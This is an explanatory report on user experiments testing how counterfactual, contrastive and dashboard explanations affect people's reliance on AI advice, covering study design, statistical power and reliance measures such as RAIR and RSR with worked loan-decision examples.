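# How explanation types and dashboards affect user reliance in AI decision support

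## What the experiments compare

A decision support system is a computer system that gives advice on a decision that a person then makes. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) notes that people work with such systems in health care, criminal justice, child welfare and hiring. The advice is often only a word or a number, and the model that produced it may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make such models' output understandable to people, have proposed many kinds of explanation to put beside the advice. To test whether an explanation helps people decide better, researchers give several groups the same cases and advice, vary what appears beside the advice, and record what each group decides and what it thinks of the system.

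### One loan application, four displays

Take an invented case. A loan officer has an application on the screen from someone who earns 2,600 a month, wants to borrow 15,000 and has repaid one earlier loan on time. The AI advises rejecting it. The officer can follow that advice or approve the loan anyway. The bank could show the same advice in four ways:

| Display | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
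| Advice alone | Reject. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Reject. With an income 400 higher, the advice would be to approve. |
| Contrastive explanation | Reject rather than approve, because the income is low for a loan of this size. |
| Dashboard | Reject. Tabs on the screen open several explanations of this advice. |

In most experiments the advice alone serves as the control condition, which is the group with which researchers compare a display.

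The dashboard needs more description than a table can hold. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, built one for a loan task much like this one. Their participants read a profile of eleven features (a feature is one item of information about the case, such as income or loan amount) and judged whether the applicant was credit worthy. Five panels were available, one at a time:

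- a plot of how a chosen feature influences credit worthiness in general;
- a feature-importance explanation, which is a display of how much each feature pushed the AI's output one way or the other;
- a counterfactual explanation, with the smallest change to the profile that would reverse the advice;
- a what-if tool, in which participants could edit the profile and get the AI's output for the edited version;
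- the path through a decision tree, a series of simple tests, that led to the advice.

A dashboard can contain the other explanation displays. A user who opens only its counterfactual panel reads much the same thing as a user shown only counterfactual explanations, and two users of the same dashboard may read quite different explanations.

### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice or handing the decision to it altogether. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that the two do not always match. A person may have to rely on a system they trust little, or may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever having assessed its advice.

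Neither reliance nor trust is good in itself, because the advice can be wrong. Suppose an AI system advises a loan officer to reject an application. If the applicant would repay the loan, an officer who follows the advice shows over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. If the applicant would default, an officer who approves the loan anyway shows under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and keeping to one's own judgment when it is wrong. The corresponding attitude, called appropriate or calibrated trust, is trust that matches how reliable the system is.

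A count of followed advice is not enough to judge reliance, because two people can follow an AI equally often and differ in how many decisions they get right. Suppose an AI advises two officers on the same ten applications, each to be approved or rejected, and is right on seven. The first officer follows all seven pieces of right advice and one of the three wrong ones, and so makes nine correct decisions. The second also follows the advice eight times, but accepts all three wrong pieces and rejects two right ones, and so makes only five correct decisions. If the first officer followed the advice every time, reliance would rise from eight to ten, but correct decisions would fall from nine to seven.

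For the colleague, though, following all of the AI's advice would raise the number of correct decisions from five to seven. Raees and Papangelis still do not count such blanket agreement as appropriate, because the user is complying with the system without telling good advice from bad. A bank that cares only about the number of correct decisions might accept it, as long as the AI stays better than its staff.

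*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as relying on advice that helps and not relying on advice that does not. A display can easily make people better at one of these and worse at the other. An explanation that made all advice more convincing, right or wrong, would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, and whether decisions improved on balance would depend on how often the AI was right.

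### Counterfactual explanations vary the input

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions, in a debate over what European data protection law requires. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 and tells the applicant that £45,000 would have been enough. In general, a counterfactual explanation has the form "The system returned output *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on. If those variables had taken the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with all others unchanged, the system would have returned *p*′."

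Many counterfactual statements are true of any one case. An income ten times as high would presumably have secured the loan too, but our loan officer would learn little from that. The ideal counterfactual, which Wachter and colleagues describe with the philosophical term "closest possible world", changes the values as little as possible. In symbols, if *f* is the model and *x* the case, the explanation gives the case *x*′ nearest to *x*, by some chosen measure of distance, for which *f*(*x*′) is the other output. The nearest case is not always the most useful one, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that several different counterfactuals will often inform people better. The loan officer might learn, for example, that a smaller loan would also have changed the advice.

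Wachter and colleagues wrote for the person the system makes a decision about. They wanted that person to understand the decision, have grounds to contest it, and see what to change to get a different result next time. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) have the same reader in mind in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, where an applicant named Alice learns that she could raise her income by $10,000 or get a master's degree. They add that a counterfactual does not explicitly answer why the bank refused her.

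Unlike Alice, a loan officer cannot raise the applicant's income and only has to decide whether the advice is sound. The counterfactual shows the officer that the AI's advice on this case depends on income and that a fairly small difference would have reversed it. An officer who thinks that 400 a month should not matter for this applicant has a reason to doubt the advice. Experiments on decision support thus test counterfactuals on different users from the ones they were designed for.

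### Contrastive explanations compare two outputs

Contrastive explanation has an older history in philosophy. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton observed that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and he called the "that" the foil. Changing the foil can change the answer. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. But if another country also had a drought and no famine, the drought does not explain why India has one and the other country does not. India's failure to store food might. On Lipton's account, the explanation has to cite a cause that made the difference between what happened and the foil. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford did not also invite him.

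*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this idea to AI researchers in a survey of work from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that when people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than some Q. Following Lipton, he calls P the "fact" and Q the "foil". His example is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods by features such as the number of legs, eyes and wings. If someone asks why the program labeled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, the answer is that the animal has six legs and spiders have eight. Leg count doesn't explain why the program chose beetle rather than fly, because flies also have six legs. In Miller's table of features, those two differ only in the number of eyes, with two for the beetle and five for the fly.

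People seldom state the foil, the alternative they have in mind when they ask why. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) stress in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that a listener has to infer it from the context. A human colleague can often guess it, but a decision support system needs another way to arrive at a foil, and designers of contrastive displays have chosen different methods.

Many explanations in existing systems have no foil, or alternative to compare with the advised option. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) call these explanations "unilateral", or one-sided, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. A one-sided explanation gives reasons only for the advised option. For example, it might list the symptoms that a treatment would relieve without saying whether another treatment would relieve some of them too.

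### Where the two kinds part

People confuse counterfactual and contrastive explanations because both involve something that did not happen. Miller distinguishes them by what is imagined. In a counterfactual, it is a different cause, such as a different income, and one asks what would follow. In a contrastive explanation, it is a different outcome, called the foil, such as the "approve" a loan officer expected when the result was "reject". In decision support, a counterfactual explanation alters the input until the output changes, while a contrastive explanation keeps the input the same and gives the reasons that favour one output over another. *Why this and not that?* (2025) makes a similar distinction in formal logic. It separates the problem of finding why a case meets one condition and not another from the problem of finding how that case differs from the closest case that meets the other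 condition.

Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are harder to tell apart when there are only two possible outputs, as Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge. Whatever moves the loan advice away from "reject" moves it to "approve", so both explanations involve the same alternative. In the invented application, both also point to income. Their content still differs, since the counterfactual gives the officer only an amount and the contrastive explanation gives only a reason. But an experimenter who used only loan decisions would have trouble showing that any difference in results came from the kind of explanation rather than the wording.

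The explanation types are easier to distinguish when there are several treatments to choose from. For example, a system that can recommend drug A, B or C for a patient in pain might recommend A.

- The counterfactual explanation alters the patient: with weaker kidneys, the advice would be B.
- The contrastive explanation with B as the foil compares two drugs for the patient as she is. Both relieve the pain, but B would interact with a medicine she already takes.
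- With C as the foil the reason is another one. Neither A nor C interacts with that medicine, but C takes weeks to work.
- A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of A, including the pain relief that all three drugs provide.

A doctor who was about to prescribe C learns nothing about C from the counterfactual. The designers could have the system look for the smallest change that leads to C, but the doctor would still be reading about a slightly different patient and would have to work out what that implies for the actual one.

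Not all papers use these terms this way. *ReasonX* (2026) uses "contrastive explanation" for a similar case with a different predicted outcome, which this report calls a counterfactual explanation. The paper avoids the word "counterfactual" because statisticians who study causes use it for something else. Verma and colleagues record another meaning of "contrastive explanation" in machine learning, which is a list of the features whose presence was enough for the output, together with those that had to be absent. It is therefore safer to compare experiments by what participants had on the screen than by the labels.

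### The course of an experiment

The loan study by He and colleagues has a typical design. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to five conditions, so that apart from the display, the groups would differ only by chance. The control group got the AI's advice without any explanation, another group got the dashboard, and three groups got explanations through a conversation with a program. Participants first answered questions about their experience with machine learning and their attitude to technology. They then completed a tutorial and a practice case before judging ten loan applications each. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time, so participants also received wrong advice that they could over-rely on. At the end, they filled in questionnaires about their trust in the system and understanding of it.

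Other studies use the same basic design but change what participants see. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan requests. Some had no AI, some saw only its advice, and others saw the advice with one of four kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), the control group saw only the model's prediction, while the other groups also saw either feature-importance scores or a counterfactual with single values or intervals. In a study of exercise recommendations with 628 participants, Buçinca and colleagues compared groups given contrastive explanations, one-sided explanations or no AI.

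Experiments also differ in when the advice appears. In a one-step procedure, the person sees the case and the advice together and decides once. In a two-step procedure, the person decides alone, then sees the advice and may revise the decision. Fogliato and colleagues used both procedures in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-ray images of dogs. Radiologists in the two-step group recorded a provisional diagnosis before pressing a button to reveal the AI's estimates.

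Researchers often call the two-step arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge. In a trial described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), the participant reads a profile of a person, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their own confidence from 1 to 7. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with a plain-language explanation, and has to pick out the features the AI highlighted to show they have read it. Finally, the participant makes a second prediction and rates their confidence again.

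The extra step of recording a first answer lets researchers see whether the officer changed it after seeing the AI's advice. In the one-step procedure, an officer who sees "reject" and rejects the application may have followed the AI or may have been going to reject it anyway. This is presumably why the procedure with a first answer has become so common. Raees and Papangelis found it, or a version with more steps, in 20 of their 22 studies. They found the one-step procedure in only four, and some studies used both.

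## The control condition and the decision procedure

An experiment shows only what a display adds to whatever the control group already has. Suppose loan officers who see advice with a counterfactual explanation decide better than officers who work without any AI. The bank still does not know whether the explanation helped, because the advice alone might have done as much. The right control depends on the question:

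| What the control group gets | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| No AI at all | The advice and the explanation together |
| The advice without an explanation | The explanation |
| The advice with a one-sided or feature-importance explanation | The type of explanation |
| The advice with empty text of equal length | Whether the mere presence of an explanation is enough |

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) used the first two controls in the same experiment. Its 300 participants each read 50 short descriptions of people. Half of the participants judged whether each person had a high income, and the other half judged whether each criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 participants had no AI, 50 saw the AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a short rule that explained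 it.

On the income task, participants who saw AI predictions were right more often than participants without AI, whether or not the predictions came with explanations. The gap between the two AI groups was not significant (p = 0.28, which means that chance would produce a gap at least this large 28 per cent of the time if the explanations made no difference). Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only predictions, they could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that explanations improve decisions. On the reoffending task, they found no significant differences. The AI was right about 69 per cent of the time on that task and unaided participants were right 64 per cent of the time, so the advice could help only a little.

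Comparing all three groups shows how much of a gain comes from the advice and how much from the explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge the fat content of meals from photographs. Participants were right 46 per cent of the time without AI, 68 per cent with advice alone and 74 per cent with advice and an explanation. The advice accounts for 22 of the 28 points gained and the explanation for six, though the two control groups had only 18 and 19 members.

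A group without AI also shows how much wrong advice lowers accuracy. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants looked at a photographed meal and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. On the meals where the AI was wrong, 49 per cent of unaided answers were right, compared with 8 per cent when people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Without the unaided figure, a reader might attribute the 8 per cent to difficult meals.

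A study testing one type of explanation should give the control group a different type. Otherwise, an advantage for contrastive explanations, for example, might come from giving people any reasons at all. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, compared two ways to support the AI's suggestions. Written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect, so the result does not show that explanations in general increase over-reliance.

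Researchers call an explanation without useful content "placebic". *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that few studies of explainable AI include one. In one study that did, placebic explanations strongly raised agreement with the AI compared with no explanation, so some of the persuasive effect credited to an explanation's reasons may come from merely seeing text. Content still matters for learning, since people did better on tests with chess puzzles after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used the same control on forecasts of household energy use and traced a rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. However, their readers were language models standing in for people, so the result still needs to be tested with human participants.

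### Varying the advice and the explanation separately

In most experiments everyone gets the same advice, but in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied both the advice and whether it came with a rationale. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, then showed them an AI recommendation and let them revise their choices. Half the participants got an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, with 30 per cent in one of the riskiest products. The other half got a conservative one from GPT-4o, with 5 per cent in that product. Half of each group also read a short rationale for the recommendation. Participants did not learn which model had produced it, so the experiment compares two portfolios and provides little evidence about the two models in general.

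No single division of a pension is correct, so Choi and colleagues needed a measure of following advice that does not depend on right answers. They placed every portfolio *p* on the line between the conservative recommendation *r*ᶜ and the aggressive one *r*ᴬ:

*a*(*p*) = (*r*ᴬ − *r*ᶜ) · (*p* − *r*ᶜ) / ‖*r*ᴬ − *r*ᶜ‖²

Each portfolio is a list of eleven percentages, and the dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The conservative recommendation scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1. The two groups' average scores would be the same if people ignored the advice and would differ by 1 if everyone copied it. The actual difference, adjusted for people's first choices, was 0.37. Choi and colleagues call this difference the pass-through.

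A rationale could have shifted everyone towards more or less risk, or it could have made people follow the recommendation they received more closely. The researchers could test these effects separately because the design crosses the rationale with the recommendation. The average shift was close to zero (−0.015, p = 0.65). Pass-through, which measures how far people moved towards the advice, was 0.32 without the rationale and 0.41 with it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18). These results don't show whether people were wise to follow the advice.

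### Deciding first or seeing the advice at once

Researchers had reason to expect the two-step procedure to reduce over-reliance. People who see the advice first may anchor on it, meaning that it influences their judgment from the start. Answering first gives them a judgment of their own to compare with the advice.

The veterinary X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues fits that expectation. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who made a provisional diagnosis first. The second group then changed only 70 of 10,560 assessments. Deciding first did not make them more accurate overall, because they resisted correct flags as well as incorrect ones. The groups had eleven and eight members, and Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not detect small differences in accuracy.

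In the carbohydrate experiment in *To Trust or to Think*, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 64 per cent of the time when the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and 48 per cent of the time with designs meant to make them think first. The second figure pools three designs. Participants made an initial decision in one, had to click a button to see the advice in another, and waited 30 seconds for it in the third. The result is often used as evidence for deciding first, but the three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports some kind of pause without showing what a first decision contributes.

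Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, isolated that step and got the opposite result. Their 298 participants played staff in a university support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. The AI was wrong about four of the students. Some participants saw its advice at once, and others decided first. In each group, about half also saw an explanation that highlighted the three features most in line with the prediction. Over-reliance was higher among people who decided first (p = 0.001), whose estimated odds of accepting a wrong prediction were roughly 1.6 times as high, with or without an explanation.

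The procedure also changed what explanations did to trust, which participants rated from 1 to 5:

| Average trust | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Advice with explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Trust was higher among people who saw explanations when the experiment used the two-step procedure, but slightly lower when it used the one-step procedure. Researchers who tested only the two-step procedure would have reported that explanations raise trust, which the one-step results contradict.

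Spillner and colleagues suggest that deciding first backfired here because people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's view of it. The circumstances also differed. The radiologists were experts doing familiar work. In the carbohydrate experiment the AI had overlooked an ingredient that anyone could see on the plate, whereas the student cases contained no such obvious clue, and participants' first answers were right only 67 per cent of the time. People unsure of their own answer may treat a disagreement as a correction. No study has yet varied these conditions together, so this is a guess. But the largest of the three experiments, and the only one of the larger two that tests a first decision by itself, found harm, so designers should not count on the extra step as a safeguard.

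Experiments that compare displays need to use the same decision procedure for both groups. For example, a contrastive explanation shown after a participant's first decision can use that decision as the foil. If the control group sees its advice immediately, any difference between the groups could come from either the explanation or the extra step of deciding first.

### Other choices that can change the result

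Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. Spillner and colleagues withheld this feedback to avoid influencing trust in the AI. People who get feedback on 50 cases can learn how often the AI fails, so an explanation may add less. A loan officer usually waits years to find out whether a borrower repays, so experiments without feedback are closer to that job.

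Payment matters more than one might expect from how casually researchers treat it. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 studies that recruited online workers. Of the 88 that described the parts of their payment, 41 mentioned only a flat fee, and researchers most often gave no reason for the amount. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why this is a problem. Let *γ* be the reward for a right answer, *β* the penalty for a wrong one and *λ* the cost of the effort of working out an answer. If the AI is right with probability *P*(AI) and the person with probability *P*(H), a person who cares only about the payoff should accept the advice whenever

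*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*)

If a right answer earns 5 pence, a wrong one costs 5 pence, and the effort feels like losing 1 penny, the last term is 0.10. Someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone then does better by accepting advice that is right only 72 per cent of the time. Apparent blind trust may therefore be a sensible response to the pay.

Holstein and colleagues tested how rewards affect reliance on AI with 180 people who classified distorted images. When a correct answer earned the same reward however people reached it, participants accepted the AI's answer without trying the task in 50.5 per cent of cases. This fell to 13.0 per cent when part of the reward went only to those who solved the image themselves, and to 19.9 per cent when that bonus applied only to images on which the AI was unsure. The drop partly overstates independent work, because many people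 who were offered the bonus on every image chose to solve an image themselves and then entered the AI's answer. Even so, two experiments on the same display could report very different reliance because one paid for accuracy and the other for taking part.

Researchers choose how many of the AI's predictions are wrong, and that number limits what they can measure. With four wrong predictions per person, as in the student experiment, an individual's over-reliance can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. The kind of error also affects whether people can spot it. When an AI mistakes one food for another, an explanation can expose the mistake because the person can compare the explanation with the picture. Spillner and colleagues picked the AI's errors at random and computed explanations to fit, and they concede that such explanations could not reveal a systematic weakness. *Biased Minds Meet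 Biased AI* (2025) deals with errors that follow a pattern, caused by class imbalance in the data. People who notice a pattern can learn when to distrust the advice.

More cases would give a finer measure, but people get tired or careless. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, list earlier studies that gave each person between 20 and 50 cases. They had 47 people guess occupations from 50 short biographies, in ten blocks with one wrong prediction each. Over-reliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block in most conditions, and people spent less and less time on each case. Splitting the series into ten short sessions to reduce fatigue did not help, but this was a poor test because participants found so many sessions annoying. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether long series produce over-reliance or people come to trust an AI over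 time. Either way, average reliance over a long series can differ from reliance in the first ten decisions.

In another study with the student task, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87 per cent of participants missed it. In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation. The hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. The 87 per cent figure therefore probably exaggerates how often people skip explanations when the AI disagrees with them. Still, an experiment of this kind measures the effect of offering an explanation, which can be much weaker than the effect of reading one.

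Some experiments ask participants to predict the AI's answer instead of making a decision, on the theory that a good explanation lets people predict the system. Researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decision they care about. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* reports both the prediction and decision versions of the fat-content task. The explanations either showed four similar meals that the AI had already classified or listed the ingredients it had recognised.

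When 183 people guessed the AI's answer, they trusted the AI more when its explanations were example meals rather than ingredient lists, and 62 per cent said they would prefer to use the version with example meals. Another 102 people made the decisions themselves, and 63 per cent of those who saw explanations preferred ingredient lists. Neither version showed a difference in overall accuracy between the two explanations. But when the AI was wrong, people making real decisions were right 63 per cent of the time with example meals and only 48 per cent with the ingredient lists that most of them preferred. A proxy task such as guessing the AI's answer can show whether people understand a model, but to measure reliance, researchers have to let people make the decisions.

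### How many participants an experiment needs

Over-reliance varies a lot between people, partly because each person meets only a few wrong pieces of advice. Suppose the rates have a standard deviation of 0.40, which is a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average, and researchers want to detect a display that lowers the average by 0.10. They accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it exists (the power). The usual approximation for the number of people per group is

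*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.40² / 0.10² ≈ 250

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. Halving the difference the study aims to detect would quadruple the number of people needed.

Comparing each of the three displays with the control creates three chances of a false alarm. If no display had any effect, three independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false alarm about 14 per cent of the time. Sharing a control group lowers that figure slightly. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each comparison has to be significant at the 1.67 per cent level. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the required sample to about 335 people per group, or 1,340 across the four groups.

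Few experiments on explanations are that large. The loan study by He and colleagues had about 61 people per group. With the same assumed spread and no correction, a study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.20. It would miss a true difference of 0.10 roughly seven times out of ten.

Sixty per group is nonetheless close to what standard planning recommends. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) gives a typical calculation, in which detecting a "medium" effect requires 53 participants per condition. Alufaisan and colleagues also planned for a medium effect, with 50 per condition. Between two groups, a medium effect is half a standard deviation, which would be 0.20 in the example above. Researchers who plan this way accept, perhaps without realizing it, that they will probably miss much smaller effects. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*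 (2024) cites a survey of 220 user studies, most of which did not justify their sample size.

Borrowing a sample size from an earlier study is also risky. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) reports a power analysis for the same comparison of six conditions on two datasets. The comparison needed 154 participants on the credit application dataset and 22,395 on the other.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect

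Researchers use a significance test to check whether the data would be surprising if the display had no effect. If the data would not be surprising, the display may have no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, helps to distinguish these cases.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a non-significant difference (p = 0.52). The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of rejecting wrong advice with and without explanations, ran from 0.69 to 1.20. If the rate without explanations is 40 per cent, the rate with them could be between about 32 and 44 per cent. A bank would want to know which end is closer to the truth, because at 32 per cent its officers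 would accept noticeably more of the AI's mistakes.

The estimate from the pension experiment is similarly uncertain. The standard errors that Choi and colleagues report imply that the rationale's effect on pass-through lies between roughly −0.04 and 0.22. At the top of that range, giving reasons would increase the influence of the advice by two-thirds.

To show that a display makes no practical difference, researchers have to specify in advance which differences are too small to matter, then show that the effect lies within that range. Lukassen and colleagues set the range at odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 and required a 95 per cent probability that the effect lay inside it. Their first experiment found no significant effect on accuracy, but the probability for the comparison between the fullest display and the barest one was only 34.8 per cent, too low by their own standard to show that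 the display made no practical difference.

Researchers can make the same mistake when comparing displays. Suppose counterfactual explanations lower over-reliance by 0.12 and contrastive ones by 0.09, each compared with advice alone, and only the first result is significant. These results don't show that only counterfactual explanations work. The two effects differ by only 0.03, and the researchers would have to test that difference directly to claim that one display is better.

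## Measuring reliance from decisions

The two-step procedure gives researchers the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer for every case. If researchers also know the correct answer, they can tell whether the user was right to follow the advice. Six common measures each summarize these records as a single number. The formulas for agreement, switching, RAIR and RSR follow *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023).

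| Measure | Formula | What researchers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final decisions that match the advice / all decisions | Advice, final answer |
| Switch fraction | changes to the AI's answer / first answers that differ from the advice | First answer, advice, final answer |
| Over-reliance rate | wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | Advice, final answer, right answer |
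| Under-reliance rate | right advice rejected / all right advice | Advice, final answer, right answer |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | changes from a wrong first answer to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice | All four |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | All four |

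In a task with two options, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. In the next table, "yes" means a case counts in both the numerator and the denominator, "no" means it counts only in the denominator, and a dash means the measure leaves it out.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Agreement | Switch | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | RAIR | RSR |
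|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | yes | – | – | no | – | – |
| right | right | wrong | no | – | – | yes | – | – |
| right | wrong | right | no | no | no | – | – | yes |
| right | wrong | wrong | yes | yes | yes | – | – | no |
| wrong | right | right | yes | yes | – | no | yes | – |
| wrong | right | wrong | no | no | – | yes | no | – |
| wrong | wrong | right | no | – | no | – | – | – |
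| wrong | wrong | wrong | yes | – | yes | – | – | – |

With three or more options, a user and an AI can give different wrong answers. The switch fraction includes these cases, but RAIR and RSR leave them out.

### Two displays with the same accuracy

Suppose loan officers judge 100 applications with an AI that is right on 70 of them. At first the officers and the AI agree on 60 applications, where both are right on 46 and wrong on 14, and the officers never change an answer when the AI agrees with it. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right on 24 and the officers on 16. With display A, the officers switch to the AI's answer in 12 of the 24 cases where it is right and in 6 of the 16 where it is wrong. With display B, they switch in 20 of the 24 and 14 of the 16.

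| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 68% | 68% |
| Agreement fraction | 78% | 94% |
| Switch fraction | 45% | 85% |
| Over-reliance rate | 67% | 93% |
| Under-reliance rate | 17% | 6% |
| RAIR | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| RSR | 0.63 | 0.13 |

With display A, the 68 right decisions include 46 shared right answers, 12 useful switches and 10 right answers that the officers kept. With display B, they include the same 46 shared answers, 20 useful switches and 2 right answers that the officers kept. A researcher who reported only accuracy would call the displays equal, but B does better on RAIR and under-reliance, while A does better on RSR and over-reliance.

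The rankings conflict in this way whenever a display makes people more willing to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. This happened in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), where participants whose explanations included examples had a higher RAIR than those with only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than those with no explanation.

The bank's choice of display should depend on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the officers. If the AI were right on 32 of the 40 disagreements rather than 24, and the officers switched at the same rates as before, display A would produce 67 right decisions and display B about 74. Readers can do this sort of calculation for a different AI if an experiment reports both RAIR and RSR rather than a single accuracy figure, at least if the switching rates carry over.

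### Agreement that the advice did not cause

The agreement fraction overstates reliance because people often reach the AI's answer on their own. In the example, officers who ignored the advice would still agree with it 60 per cent of the time. With display A, only 18 of the 78 agreements involve a change of mind. This problem grows as the task gets easier, because a competent user and a competent AI will mostly give the same right answers.

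The problem is smaller within one experiment. If two randomly assigned groups judge the same cases, they should agree with the AI about equally often before they see its advice, so the 16-point gap between A and B still reflects the effect of the displays. But if the agreement fraction is 78 per cent in one study and 94 per cent in another, the difference may be due only to different tasks. In a one-step experiment, researchers can estimate the starting level by checking how often the answers of a group without AI match the AI's advice.

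The over-reliance rate has the same weakness. The officers and the AI share 14 of the AI's 30 wrong answers. Officers who ignored the advice would still be counted as following it in those 14 cases, giving an over-reliance rate of 47 per cent. Reporting display A's 67 per cent without that baseline makes the AI seem responsible for mistakes that the officers would have made anyway.

### Appropriate reliance as a pair of numbers

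RAIR and RSR are meant to separate the effect of advice from cases where the person would have given the same answer without it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed reporting the two together. They argue that it matters ethically whether AI advice led someone to abandon the right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out shared answers because, if the user keeps one, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on themselves. If the user abandons it, they have followed neither, and the researchers regard the result as collaboration rather than reliance. But an explanation might make an officer notice something that both the officer and the AI had overlooked, and the officer might then correct the shared mistake. Neither RAIR nor RSR would measure this benefit of the display.

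A user with a score of 1 on both measures accepts right advice whenever their own answer was wrong and keeps every right answer against wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues do not expect anyone to achieve this, because some AI errors are random and have no pattern a person could learn to spot. Their threshold for calling reliance appropriate is lower: the person with the AI must be right more often than the person alone and the AI alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. If users never change shared answers, they beat the AI alone when

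RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*

Here *IA* is the number of cases where the user's first answer is right and the advice is incorrect, and *CA* is the number where the first answer is wrong and the advice is correct. The left side counts the AI's mistakes that the user avoids, and the right side counts the useful advice that the user rejects. These counts are 10 and 12 with display A, and 2 and 4 with display B. Both groups of officers get 68 decisions right, two fewer than the AI's 70, so neither shows appropriate reliance by this standard. Both still improve on their 62 right first answers, which would matter to a bank that has to leave the decision to its staff.

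Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the AI's prediction, and the rest also saw which words had pushed the prediction one way or the other. RAIR was 0.30 without these explanations and 0.39 with them (p = 0.05), while RSR was 0.72 without them and 0.69 with them (p = 0.54). They conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow more advice, which would have lowered RSR significantly. That conclusion is too strong, because a non-significant difference doesn't rule out a real drop in RSR.

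They also take the control group's RSR of 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly shows that people were reluctant to switch at all. The group gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28 per cent of the time and a wrong answer for right advice 30 per cent of the time, so they switched almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. With explanations, the two rates were 31 and 39 per cent, which suggests slightly better judgment of the advice.

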